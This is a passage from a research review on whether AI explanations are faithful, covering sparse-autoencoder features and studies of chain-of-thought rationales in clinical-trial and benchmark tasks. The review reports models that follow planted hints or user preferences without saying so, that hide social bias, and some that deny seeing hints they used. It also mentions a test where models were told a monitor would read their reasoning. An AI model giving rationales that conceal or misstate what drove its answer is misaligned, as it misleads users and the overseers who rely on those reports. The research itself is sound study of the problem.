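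They then ranked the SAE's 16,384 features by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's, and separately by how much a tiny change in the feature would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. That is well above the 0.6 expected by chance, but most of the features closest to the probe's direction were not among those to which the model was most sensitive.

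Next they subtracted sets of 16 features, let the model finish and counted how many answers flipped.

| How they chose the 16 features | Answers flipped | Shift in the probe's own output |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest match to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Greatest effect of a tiny change | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Match to the probe combined with how active the feature is | 17.6% | 0.40 |
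| At random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features that best matched the probe's direction changed the probe's output three times as much as the features high in both rankings, but flipped half as many of the model's answers. A list of those features would therefore mostly explain the probe rather than the model.

The paper's title claims more than this result supports, though. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the model did use what the probe had found. Removing sixteen features chosen by both direction and activity had nearly the same effect. The mistake was to choose features by the probe's weights alone, ignoring how active they were. A readout like System A's avoids that mistake because a concept contributes only when it is present, but this doesn't show that Llama uses the concept.

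Removing the features high in both rankings didn't make the model honest. In a run of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 answers that flipped went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, removing the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and removing those high only in the probe's ranking flipped 8.5%, a narrower gap than before. They studied one model at one layer with one SAE, and they say the result may not carry over to others.

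Defenders of SAEs can point to a much larger set of interventions. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features tied to a single word, for which the expected effect is clear. They subtracted each feature wherever it was active and measured the change in the model's score for its word. For comparison, they subtracted random features of similar strength. Removing the matching features lowered the scores significantly more than removing random ones in 178 of the 208 layers tested, across seven combinations of model and SAE. The effect on the output generally grew with depth, while removals in early layers disrupted the layers that followed more.

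This is good evidence that many SAE features affect the output, but "necessary" is a strong word for effects of this size. Just over half of the features were for ordinary nouns. Removing one of these lowered the noun's score by 0.063 on average, which cuts its odds against any other word by about 6%. Removing a feature for numbers had a larger effect, lowering the score by 0.52 on average and the odds by about 41%.

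The network can also compensate for a removed feature. For SAEs from the LlamaScope collection, the word stayed close to its former rank after 96–98% of removals, apparently because other features carried the same information. For most of the SAEs on Gemma models, the figure was 62–71%. Cho and colleagues attribute the difference to how each collection was trained, but the LlamaScope SAEs in these full comparisons belonged to different language models from the others, so the models may be partly responsible. The effects still differed when the researchers compared two kinds of SAE on the same Gemma models, matching features word for word, so an effect found with one SAE has to be checked with another.

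The concept "prior treatment or procedure with a specific time window" is also much more complex than a feature for one word, and nobody could say in advance exactly which outputs it should change.

### Trained features compared with random ones

A causal effect doesn't prove that an SAE has found the units in which the network computes, because a randomly chosen direction can have effects too. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much of an SAE's performance depends on learning the right directions. They trained three handicapped versions:

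- one with each feature's direction fixed at a random value, so that only the rule for activating it could be learned;
- one with directions that could move, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points;
- one with a random rule for when each feature is active, so that training could adjust only the activation thresholds and the directions.

The best handicapped versions came close to normal SAEs on several standard measures. When a language model named the features and used the names to predict where they would be active, it was right 87% of the time, compared with 90% for normal SAEs. Detecting a concept such as sentiment from the most relevant feature scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 for normal SAEs.

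Another measure tests whether swapping feature values can change one fact without changing a related one, such as making the model place Paris in Japan but still have Parisians speaking French. The handicapped SAEs scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72. Features can therefore have convincing names and allow successful edits even when their directions aren't fully learned.

Most of these close results come from the version whose directions could move. That version is not fully random, because training could still change its directions substantially. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component of 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma-2-2B, the main model in the study, activations have 2,304 dimensions and two unrelated directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 is large.

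The strictly random versions did worse on some measures. An SAE with fixed directions reconstructed 58% of the variation in the activations, compared with 79% for the movable version and 85% for a normal SAE. It scored around 0.6 on editing facts. But it matched the normal SAE at detecting concepts from one feature, and both scored 0.70 at one setting. Among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

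Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions to test whether SAEs would recover them. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, four SAE designs each reconstructed about 71% of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all among the most common, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while a closely related design recovered 3 of the 3,200 and still reconstructed about two thirds of the variation.

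They present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, and that seems right. Some tests, such as Shen's check against expert-marked attributes, do separate learned features from random ones, although in Shen's work the two kinds of feature predicted trial completion about equally well.

### Running the model on the reconstruction

Researchers can also test all of an SAE's features together by replacing the network's activation with the SAE's reconstruction and running the later layers on it. If the output changes a lot, the SAE has left out something the model uses.

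Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, turned this test into a mathematical bound. They measure the model's loss in bits, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the word that actually comes next. For Llama-3-8B, guessing uniformly over the vocabulary costs 16.97 bits, and the unaltered model has a loss of 5.29. The bound has three terms:

loss of the original model ≤ loss with the reconstruction + average change in loss + 16.97 × share of texts that need an unfamiliar feature

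A feature is unfamiliar if it never appeared in a separate set of calibration texts. The full bound adds an allowance for sampling error, which shrinks as the number of test texts grows. At layer 30 the three terms are 6.21, 0.92 and 0.05 bits, for a total of about 7.17 bits.

| Layer of Llama-3-8B | Loss with the reconstruction | Same most likely next token | Lowest possible bound |
|---|---|---|---|
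| 4 | 15.7 bits | 1% | 26.3 bits |
| 16 | 10.7 bits | 18% | 17.05 bits |
| 20 | 8.7 bits | 36% | 12.5 bits |
| 30 | 6.2 bits | 67% | 7.2 bits |

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count the bound as informative if it is below 16.97 bits, the value for uniform guessing. At layers 4, 8, 12 and 16, the bound can never be informative, however many texts they test. Under a stricter version that holds for every possible set of familiar features of the same size, the bound first became informative with 450,000 test texts at layer 20 and with 10,000 at layer 30.

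A pass guarantees only that, with a chosen level of confidence, the original model's average loss on similar text is below the stated number. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal can bound the same loss more tightly without any SAE, so the certificate mainly tests whether a bound obtained through the SAE's reconstruction is still informative. The pass mark is also low, since layer 20 passes even though the reconstruction changes the most likely next token 64% of the time. They state that the certificate doesn't cover the meaning or causal role of any single feature.

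Some of the damage at early layers might come from the test, which keeps only the largest feature values even for SAEs trained with a different rule. In GPT-2 Small, the bound hardly varied between layers. A low score for one SAE therefore doesn't show that early layers score low in general.

This reconstruction error doesn't matter for System A's forecasts, because the readout uses the features directly and doesn't rebuild the activation. It does matter when someone uses the same SAE to explain Llama's writing, because the part of the activation that the SAE fails to capture may have determined the answer.

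### When two exact explanations disagree

SAEs that reconstruct well can still find different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. They matched each feature with its best counterpart in the other SAE and counted it as shared if the two were similar enough both in what activated them and in what they added to the reconstruction. For Pythia 160M, a small model, 42% of features were shared, compared with 30% for Llama 3 8B with a dictionary of about 131,000 features.

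Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one SAE still had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these features were readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The feature paired with it in another SAE had a quite different meaning. Older SAE designs were more stable. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up the activations but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

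More training data makes the features more repeatable. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at the smaller amounts, so a good reconstruction score is little evidence that the features would stay the same with more data.

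The instability may be less serious than these percentages suggest. Ghosh and colleagues describe work by Gerasimov and colleagues in which the unstable features contributed little to reconstruction or prediction, and clustered in groups of directions that did recur between runs. Two SAEs might then capture the same information but divide it into features differently. This would matter less for accurate forecasts than for explanations, which name individual features.

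Explanations can disagree even when the activations stay the same. Tiwari and colleagues fitted logistic regression to their true-or-false task with different penalties on the size of the weights. Accuracy on the training data stayed between 98% and 100%, but the most heavily weighted features changed. Of the 30 features with the largest weights when there was no penalty, about 23 stayed in the top 30 under a light penalty, 18 under a moderate one and only 4 under a strong one. The team left logistic regression out of its main experiments for this reason.

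For example, suppose the concepts "feasibility study" and "pilot trial" are either both present or both absent in every past protocol. One readout gives "feasibility study" a weight of 0.8 and "pilot trial" a weight of zero, and another readout swaps these weights. The two readouts make identical forecasts for all the past trials. For a protocol with both concepts, a fully accurate explanation of the first readout is that "feasibility study" multiplied the odds of termination by 2.2, and a fully accurate explanation of the second is that "pilot trial" did.

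So the disagreement doesn't make either explanation unfaithful, and we don't need to find out which is correct. The choice of readout can still matter for future cases. If a new protocol mentions a pilot trial but lacks the other concept, one readout will more than double the predicted odds of termination and the other will leave them unchanged.

Neither explanation can support a claim about why trials stop or which concept Llama relies on. Both readouts fit the past trials equally well, so those trials can't show which one is right. Anyone making such a claim should at least refit the readout with other penalties and other SAEs, and trust only the concepts that keep appearing. In this example, one could conclude only that some mixture of "feasibility study" and "pilot trial" predicts termination. To find out whether Llama uses either concept in its own answers, researchers would still have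 to switch them off inside Llama.

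## Do generated rationales report what changed the answer?

Researchers can test generated rationales without looking inside the model. They change part of the input, keep the cases where the answer changes, and check whether the rationale mentions what they changed. If an added sentence flips the answer, it helped cause the new answer, even if the rationale doesn't mention it.

### A suggested answer in the prompt

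Suppose the question is which planet has the shortest day, and the options are (A) Earth, (B) Jupiter, (C) Mars and (D) Saturn.

1. The model answers the plain question and picks Jupiter, which is right.
2. The researchers add a sentence saying that a professor of astronomy believes the answer is D. The model now picks Saturn.
3. The researchers look for the professor in the rationale for Saturn.

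A rationale passes if it gives the professor's opinion as a reason. It fails if it mentions only that Saturn is a gas giant and gas giants spin fast, even though this is true and may have contributed to the answer. It also fails if it states that the model relied only on the planets' rotation periods. This second failure is worse because the statement about the model is false, but most studies would count both failures the same way. If the model still answers Jupiter, the hint had no visible effect and the trial doesn't count.

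In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added cues to the questions they gave models. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), these cues shifted the models' answers without appearing in the chains of thought. Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues edited the chain instead of the question, by cutting it short, adding mistakes or rewording it. How much the answer depended on the chain varied widely between tasks. These edits test whether the model uses the text, not whether the text mentions everything that influenced the answer.

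In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) trained a second model to insert words that would change a model's answer, then checked whether the new explanation mentioned them. On commonsense questions, the second model found an insertion that changed the answer but was missing from the explanation in up to 46% of cases. Adding random insertions raised the highest figure to 59%. These figures count cases where the search found at least one such insertion, so they don't measure how often ordinary explanations omit something important.

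### Comparing stated reasons with measured effects

A hint test covers only the cue that researchers planted. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) measures how much every concept in a question influences the answer and compares this with how often the model's explanations cite that concept. A concept here is a piece of information in the question, such as a person's age, not a feature inside the model.

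In the researchers' opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It preferred the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the woman, now the older candidate, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

The causal effect of a concept is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers after and before an edit. It is zero if the answers stay the same and grows as they move apart. In the example, the share of answers choosing the first candidate rose from 26% to 70%, so

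effect of gender = 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74) ≈ 0.42

If a concept has several alternative values, its effect is the average over them. The explanation-implied effect is the share of explanations, across the original and edited questions, that cite the concept as an influence. This share is 0 for gender and about 0.67 for age. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between the two effects across its concepts. A score near 1 means the explanations mostly cite the concepts that matter, and a negative score means they tend to cite the ones that matter less.

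To apply this to whole datasets, Matton and colleagues had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question, propose other values for them, and rewrite the question with one concept changed. Some edits swapped information between two people, and others removed it. For medical questions, the edits only removed information, because it is unclear how a small change in a clinical measurement should affect the answer. Each model then answered every version 50 times.

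Fifty answers give a noisy estimate, so a Bayesian model estimates the effects for all the questions together. It assumes that concepts of the same kind, such as social identity, have effects of similar size across a dataset, though the effects can differ in direction. This moves uncertain estimates towards the typical size for their kind. A second model similarly moves each question's faithfulness score towards the dataset average.

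The first dataset contained ambiguous questions that invite social stereotypes. In one, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the question is who is generally incompetent. Each cell below gives a concept's causal effect and the share of explanations that cited it.

| Concept | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
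|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37, cited 100% | 0.03, cited 100% | 0.03, cited 55% |
| The event they signed up for | 0.04, cited 2% | 0.03, cited 0% | 0.03, cited 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28, cited 2% | 0.64, cited 0% | 0.03, cited 10% |
| Faithfulness score | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

GPT-4o always cited what the men were doing, which hardly affected its answers, and never cited their wealth, which affected them most. The plain correlation between the figures in its column is −0.50. The Bayesian estimate is less negative because the average for the dataset is positive. Its 90% interval is wide, from −0.92 to 0.28, because the score is based on only three concepts.

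The models nearly always answered that the question could not be settled, and the GPT models gave its ambiguity as the reason. But when the researchers removed the mention of the men's wealth, which left the question just as ambiguous, both GPT models often chose the man asking for help. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had made the models avoid choosing when a question mentioned social groups. When the researchers instead swapped the men's wealth, so that the man asking for help was the rich one, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to choose him, and its explanations did not reveal this bias either.

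The table gives the average scores for 30 questions from each dataset, with 90% intervals.

| Questions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) |
| Medical exams | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The weakest model has the highest score on both datasets, but the intervals overlap so much that this ordering may be due to chance. A higher score also doesn't mean the remaining failures are less harmful. GPT-3.5's rationales more often hid social bias, while GPT-4o's more often hid the apparent influence of safety training.

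One medical question describes a young woman with signs of anorexia who collapses at cheerleading practice, and asks for the best long-term treatment. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect of any concept on Claude's answer (0.32), but Claude never cited it in its explanations. It nearly always cited her vital signs and her refusal of further treatment, which had effects of 0.07 and 0.10. These explanations seem misleading, but the 0.32 may be too high. The sentence that gives her mental state also says that she is anorexic, so an edit that removed both facts would exaggerate the effect of her mental state. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o made some editing errors and that their method can mishandle related concepts.

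### Rates for reasoning models

Newer reasoning models write a long chain of thought and then a separate final answer, so they may mention a hint in one but not the other. Young gave 12 open models 498 multiple-choice questions, from general knowledge to graduate-level science, and added hints pointing to a wrong option. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the suggested option. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain of thought openly relied on the hint.

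| Hint | Influenced answers | Chain acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data tags in the prompt list this answer as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

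The chains mentioned the hint in 69.7% of all these cases, but the last two hints supply 59% of the cases. Weighting every hint equally gives an average of about 63%. The chains mentioned the hint least often when the model had followed one attributed to a professor or to its own supposed earlier answer, although Young had expected the subtler hints to go unmentioned most often.

The next table shows eight of the models. The last two columns come from a cruder search for words related to the hint, so they show only whether the hint was mentioned.

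| Model | Chain acknowledged the hint | Hint words in the chain | Hint words in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
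| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

The other four models acknowledged between 56% and 63% of influential hints. Size didn't reliably predict the rate, since QwQ-32B scored 56% and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, with about as many weights, scored 81%. A model's average doesn't predict its rate for a particular hint either. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the automatic-grader hint 96% of the time but the professor hint only 24%.

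Young's 75% for DeepSeek-R1 is almost twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported in 2025. Young's hints were more explicit, and the model version and grading standard may also have differed. None of these rates should be treated as a fixed property of a model.

Most readers of rationales see only the final answer, so the last column is the important one for them. Young describes the gap between chain and answer as suppression. That may be too strong, since the prompt asked the model only to choose an option, and a short answer leaves out nearly everything. But someone who saw only GPT-OSS-120B's final answers would have found no sign of the hints.

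### Preferences and labels

Assistants are more likely to see signs of what the user would like to hear than a leaked exam answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models questions on matters such as a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each prompt also revealed a preference, for example that the user was liberal or conservative. The preference appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a set of retrieved emails. It was either summarised or left for the model to infer from the raw material.

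Their standard is stricter than Young's, because the chain has to state a decision to tailor the answer. They then calculate

unreported adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose chain states the decision)

If half the answers follow the preference and 40% of those chains state the decision, unreported adoption is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%.

Every model stated the decision more often when the preference was in the user's message than when it came from a tool, by between 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) and 77 (OLMo 3.1 32B). Every model also stated it more often for a summary than for raw material. Unreported adoption was higher for tool results, by between 3 points (Gemma 4 E4B) and 21 (Qwen 3.5 27B). The gap was about 6 points for GLM 5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B, and 17 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

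These figures probably overstate hidden influence. Gema and colleagues counted an answer if it took the preferred side and the same model had taken no firm position without the cue. With only two sides, some answers would have matched the preference by coincidence, and in those cases there was no influence for the chain to report. Coincidences would also make up a larger share of matches where the cue had less effect. Answers followed tool results somewhat less often than user messages, so this could account for part of the gap.

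Instructions didn't reliably help. Asking the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap for seven models and widened it for four. For four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models got worse at reporting preferences in the user's message. Telling the models that a monitor would read their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

A rationale can also reflect a cue that had no effect on the decision. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, asked five small language models to judge which of two summaries was better. In most trials the summaries were paraphrases with the same content, and only the labels changed. A label might attribute a summary, correctly or not, to a language model or an older program. When misleading labels left the verdict unchanged, about 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations still used language closer to the description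 of the favoured label. Showing that the labels caused this would require a comparable figure from unlabelled trials.

The verdicts give clearer evidence. When models that had judged summaries under swapped labels were given the true labels, they changed their verdicts 76–85% of the time. Asking them to reason through accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency first made almost no difference. Making them quote their evidence and commit to it before scoring cut the rate of changed verdicts to 5–22%, though perhaps partly because they then declared most equivalent summaries tied.

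When Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text, 48–70% of the explanations produced by reasoning through the criteria described the padding as a merit, compared with 30–55% under a plain prompt and 15–26% with fixed evidence. More detailed reasoning can therefore create more opportunities to present a cue as evidence. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and one of their results is hard to believe. They found an average distance of 0.75–0.81 between explanations even when the verdict stayed the same, but by their own formula this requires the two texts' embeddings to point in largely opposite directions.

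### Checking rationales against internal features

Tests on text alone need something in the input to change, and they can't show how the model used that part of the input. Some researchers now also compare rationales with the model's activations. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model relies on the same internal features with and without a chain of thought.

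1. The model answers a question directly, and the researchers record its activation at the answer.
2. It writes a chain of thought and answers again, and they record the activation at the same point.
3. One sparse autoencoder encodes both activations, which gives a list of the features active in both.
4. The researchers subtract those shared features from the direct run and measure how far the probability of the answer falls.

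If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.30, the score is 0.60. Wang and colleagues use only questions on which the two answers agree.

Across five models with up to nine billion weights, removing the shared features lowered the probability almost as much as removing the same number of the strongest features. Removing the same number of other active features had almost no effect. The overlap between the two sets of features was a poor predictor of the size of the effect. Cases with above-average overlap were only 8% more likely than cases in general to have an above-average effect. The scores also depended heavily on the layer, differing by up to 0.3 between neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

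This adds a causal test of influences that nobody planted. In a question about Chinese folk art, the features shared by Gemma-2-9B's two runs included one for Chinese-to-English translations in exam-style text, which the chain didn't discuss. Wang and colleagues report that some features with large effects never appear in the chain's wording.

A high score doesn't show that the chain is true, though. The calculation uses the activations at the answer, not the text of the chain. If the professor's hint determined both the direct answer and the answer after the chain, features for the hint could be active in both runs. Removing them would lower the probability of Saturn, and the score would be high even if the chain never mentioned the professor.

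*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares the chain of thought with the model's computation sentence by sentence. The detector traces a few informative tokens in each sentence using circuit tracing, which replaces parts of the network with sparse features and estimates how much each active feature contributes to the next token. It then compares how the traces relate to each other with how the sentences relate to each other in the model's ordinary activations. A large mismatch counts as a sign of unfaithfulness.

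On chains written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the detector was right 69% of the time for logic questions and 78% for questions that invite common misconceptions. A language model that read only the text was right 53% and 61% of the time. The advantage is much smaller on F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms. The detector's F1 was 1 to 4 points higher than that of the best earlier method on each dataset.

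Annotators labelled each case in this test by looking for signs of unfaithfulness. Shen and colleagues trained their detector to reproduce those labels, so its accuracy shows that internal evidence helps predict annotators' judgements. If the detector found an influence that left no visible sign, the finding would count as an error. A better test would use cases where researchers had planted the influence and so knew what the chain should mention.

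### Does leaving out a hint make a rationale unfaithful?

A rationale has to be short, and a chain of thought can list the steps that led to Saturn and leave out the professor's hint without saying anything false. To separate such omissions from unfaithfulness, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* samples many chains for the same question and measures how often at least one chain in a group acknowledges the hint. With a professor's hint, Gemma 3 4B approached 90% for groups of 16, while the other two models stayed below 50%. With hints hidden in metadata or in a pattern of black squares, larger groups made little difference. The paper concludes that many omissions of the professor's hint are due to chance, while omissions of the other hints have a more systematic cause.

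The difference between hints is informative, but we can infer little about any single rationale from the 90%. If each chain independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, about 90% of groups of 16 would contain at least one mention (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89). A person who asked for only one explanation would usually get one that doesn't mention the hint.

A hint might also change the answer by changing what the model writes in its chain. *Thought Branches* (2025) considers the possibility that a hint introduces a slight bias that builds up as the model writes. The professor's opinion could lead the model to recall facts that favour Saturn, and those facts could then determine the answer. In that case, every step in the chain would be a real cause of the answer, and the chain would omit only why the model recalled those facts and not others.

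*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) allows for such cases by treating sufficiency, necessity and completeness as separate properties. A chain can be necessary for the answer and still omit part of the prompt that affected it. The paper requires all three properties for faithfulness, which is reasonable if someone relies on the chain to reveal hidden influences. An incomplete chain may be good enough for checking an argument about planets. The omission rates are therefore good evidence that a cue can influence the answer without being mentioned, but weaker evidence that the stated reasons are untrue.

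Some rationales contain false claims. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier tests in which reasoning models denied seeing hints that they had demonstrably used. Brevity doesn't excuse these denials, because the models could have used the same space to mention the hints.

The nursing example is almost as clear. When the younger candidate was a woman, GPT-3.5 favoured her in one explanation for her problem-solving skills. When the older candidate was a woman, it suggested in another that her age and experience gave her an advantage. Each candidate's age and skills were the same in both versions, so they can't explain why the preference switched. Anyone who believed the explanations would expect the model to prefer the same candidate after the genders were swapped.

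The hint studies don't measure how common false reasons are, because they count only whether a rationale mentions the cue. Changing the stated reason and checking whether the answer changes would be a more direct test, but it can make a true reason look false. If two facts each suffice for the same answer, removing either one alone leaves the answer unchanged. Researchers would need to remove the facts together as well as separately before concluding that the stated reason is false.

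## Can one test compare the two kinds of explanation?

Deleting text can test both kinds of explanation, provided that each points to passages in the input. System A gives a passage for every concept it lists, and System B quotes the protocol. If those passages drove the prediction, removing them should change it. Other tests are more limited, because switching off a network's features requires access to its activations, and planting a hint shows only whether a rationale mentions that hint.

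### Deleting the evidence or keeping only the evidence

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this idea into two scores. ERASER is a collection of seven datasets in which people have marked the parts of each text that support the right answer. Let m(x) be the probability that a model gives to its original answer for the text x, and let r be the passages that an explanation cites. Then

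comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because the model should become less confident without the evidence. Sufficiency should be low, because the evidence alone should nearly reproduce the prediction.

An explanation can score well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness. Suppose two passages in a protocol describe the trial as a pilot, and the explanation cites only one. The model may make the same prediction from that passage alone, which gives a good sufficiency score. Deleting the passage changes little because the other contains the same information, so comprehensiveness is poor. The length of the explanation also affects the scores. An explanation that cites the whole text gets perfect sufficiency, and deleting everything it cites leaves the model with no input.

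Shen controls for length by also deleting as many random passages as cited ones, with a similar total length. In an invented example, a system predicts termination for a protocol.

| Text the system reads | Probability of termination | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Whole protocol | 0.70 | |
| Cited passages deleted | 0.415 | 0.285 |
| Random passages deleted | 0.59 | 0.11 |
| Only the cited passages | 0.62 | 0.08 |
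| Only the random passages | 0.46 | 0.24 |

The comprehensiveness ratio is 0.285/0.11, or 2.6. For sufficiency, Shen divides the random change by the cited change, which gives 0.24/0.08, or 3.0. A faithful explanation should score above 1 on both ratios, and a score of 1 means the cited passages are no better than random ones.

Shen's scores also ignore the direction of the change, unlike ERASER's. A rise from 0.70 to 0.80 after deletion would count as much as a fall to 0.60, even if the explanation had cited the deleted passages as evidence for termination. Shen therefore reports separately how often the prediction moved in the expected direction.

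### Shen's comparison of Systems A and B

The comparison covers 250 protocols for each of two tasks, predicting trial completion and estimating the number of participants. System A cites a passage for each of its five largest contributions. The language models, deepseek-v4-flash and GPT-5.6-terra, quote up to five passages each. After every edit, the same system predicts again. The table gives the average change in the probability of termination for the first task and in the natural logarithm of the estimate for the second. A change of 0.35 in the logarithm multiplies or divides the estimate by about 1.4.

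| Task and system | Cited deleted | Random deleted | Ratio | Only cited kept | Only random kept | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion, System A | 0.133 | 0.051 | 2.6 | 0.073 | 0.157 | 2.2 |
| Completion, deepseek-v4-flash | 0.152 | 0.110 | 1.4 | 0.226 | 0.275 | 1.2 |
| Completion, GPT-5.6-terra | 0.109 | 0.091 | 1.2 | 0.140 | 0.174 | 1.2 |
| Sample size, System A | 0.346 | 0.187 | 1.9 | 0.247 | 0.360 | 1.5 |
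| Sample size, deepseek-v4-flash | 0.512 | 0.282 | 1.8 | 0.345 | 0.673 | 2.0 |
| Sample size, GPT-5.6-terra | 0.442 | 0.244 | 1.8 | 0.363 | 0.679 | 1.9 |

System A is clearly ahead on trial completion. On sample size, the three systems perform equally well when the cited passages are removed, and the language models do better when only those passages remain. The claim in the paper's introduction that System A's explanations are more faithful under deletion is too strong, because it is not limited to trial completion.

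Even on trial completion, the ranking depends on the comparison with random passages. Deleting each system's own evidence changed the probability by 0.152 for deepseek-v4-flash and 0.133 for System A, so deepseek-v4-flash would rank higher on the size of the change alone. But deleting random text also changed deepseek-v4-flash's probability by 0.110. The ratio of the two changes is the better measure here, because the raw change favors systems that react strongly to any edit.

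Shen also counted the predictions that stayed exactly the same after the cited passages were removed. Among the predictions that changed, Shen calculated the share that moved in the expected direction.

| System | Completion: unchanged | Completion: expected direction | Sample size: unchanged | Sample size: expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0% | 79% | 0% | 76% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 37% | 73% | 9% | 71% |
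| GPT-5.6-terra | 14% | 74% | 25% | 68% |

The differences in direction are small enough that chance could explain some of them. System A's 79% may be more interesting. Its sum is exact, yet about a fifth of its predictions moved the wrong way when the evidence was deleted. This can happen because deleting a sentence may also switch other concepts on or off. The deletion test therefore checks whether the passage beside a concept is what put the concept into the sum, which the exactness of the sum doesn't show.

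### Systems that react differently to deletion

Each explanation faces a test on its own system, so the scores also reflect how the two systems respond to missing text.

Deletion tests suit an additive readout because deleting the last passage that activates a concept removes that concept's factor and leaves the other weights unchanged. A language model's prediction that a trial is small may rest on several cues, each sufficient alone, such as the word "pilot" in the title and the use of a single hospital. If the rationale quotes only the title, deleting the title may not change the prediction, even though the title was a reason for it.

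Repetition lowers System A's score too. System A cites one passage per concept, but 42% of the concepts it cites on trial completion are also active elsewhere in the protocol. Those concepts stay active when the cited passage is deleted, so, as Shen points out, the test understates System A's comprehensiveness. Nobody has measured whether repetition lowers System A's score more than the language models' scores.

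Another difference is that System A computes a probability to any number of decimal places, while deepseek-v4-flash writes one as text and used only 14 different values, all multiples of 5%. Shen says this is why so many of its predictions stayed the same. It probably doesn't explain the low ratio, though. Suppose that deleting the evidence lowers the model's underlying estimate by 2 percentage points. After rounding to the nearest 5%, the stated probability would stay the same in about 60% of cases and fall by 5 points in the other 40%, so the average fall would still be 2 points.

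A more awkward difference is that the language models read all of each protocol, which Shen cuts at 3,000 characters, while System A reads only the first 512 tokens. If some of the random passages came after that point, deleting them couldn't affect System A, which would make its ratio look better. Deleting an early passage also moves later text into the first 512 tokens, so System A may then detect concepts that were absent from its original input. Giving every system the same 512 tokens would fix the first problem, and blanking out passages without shifting the later text would fix the second.

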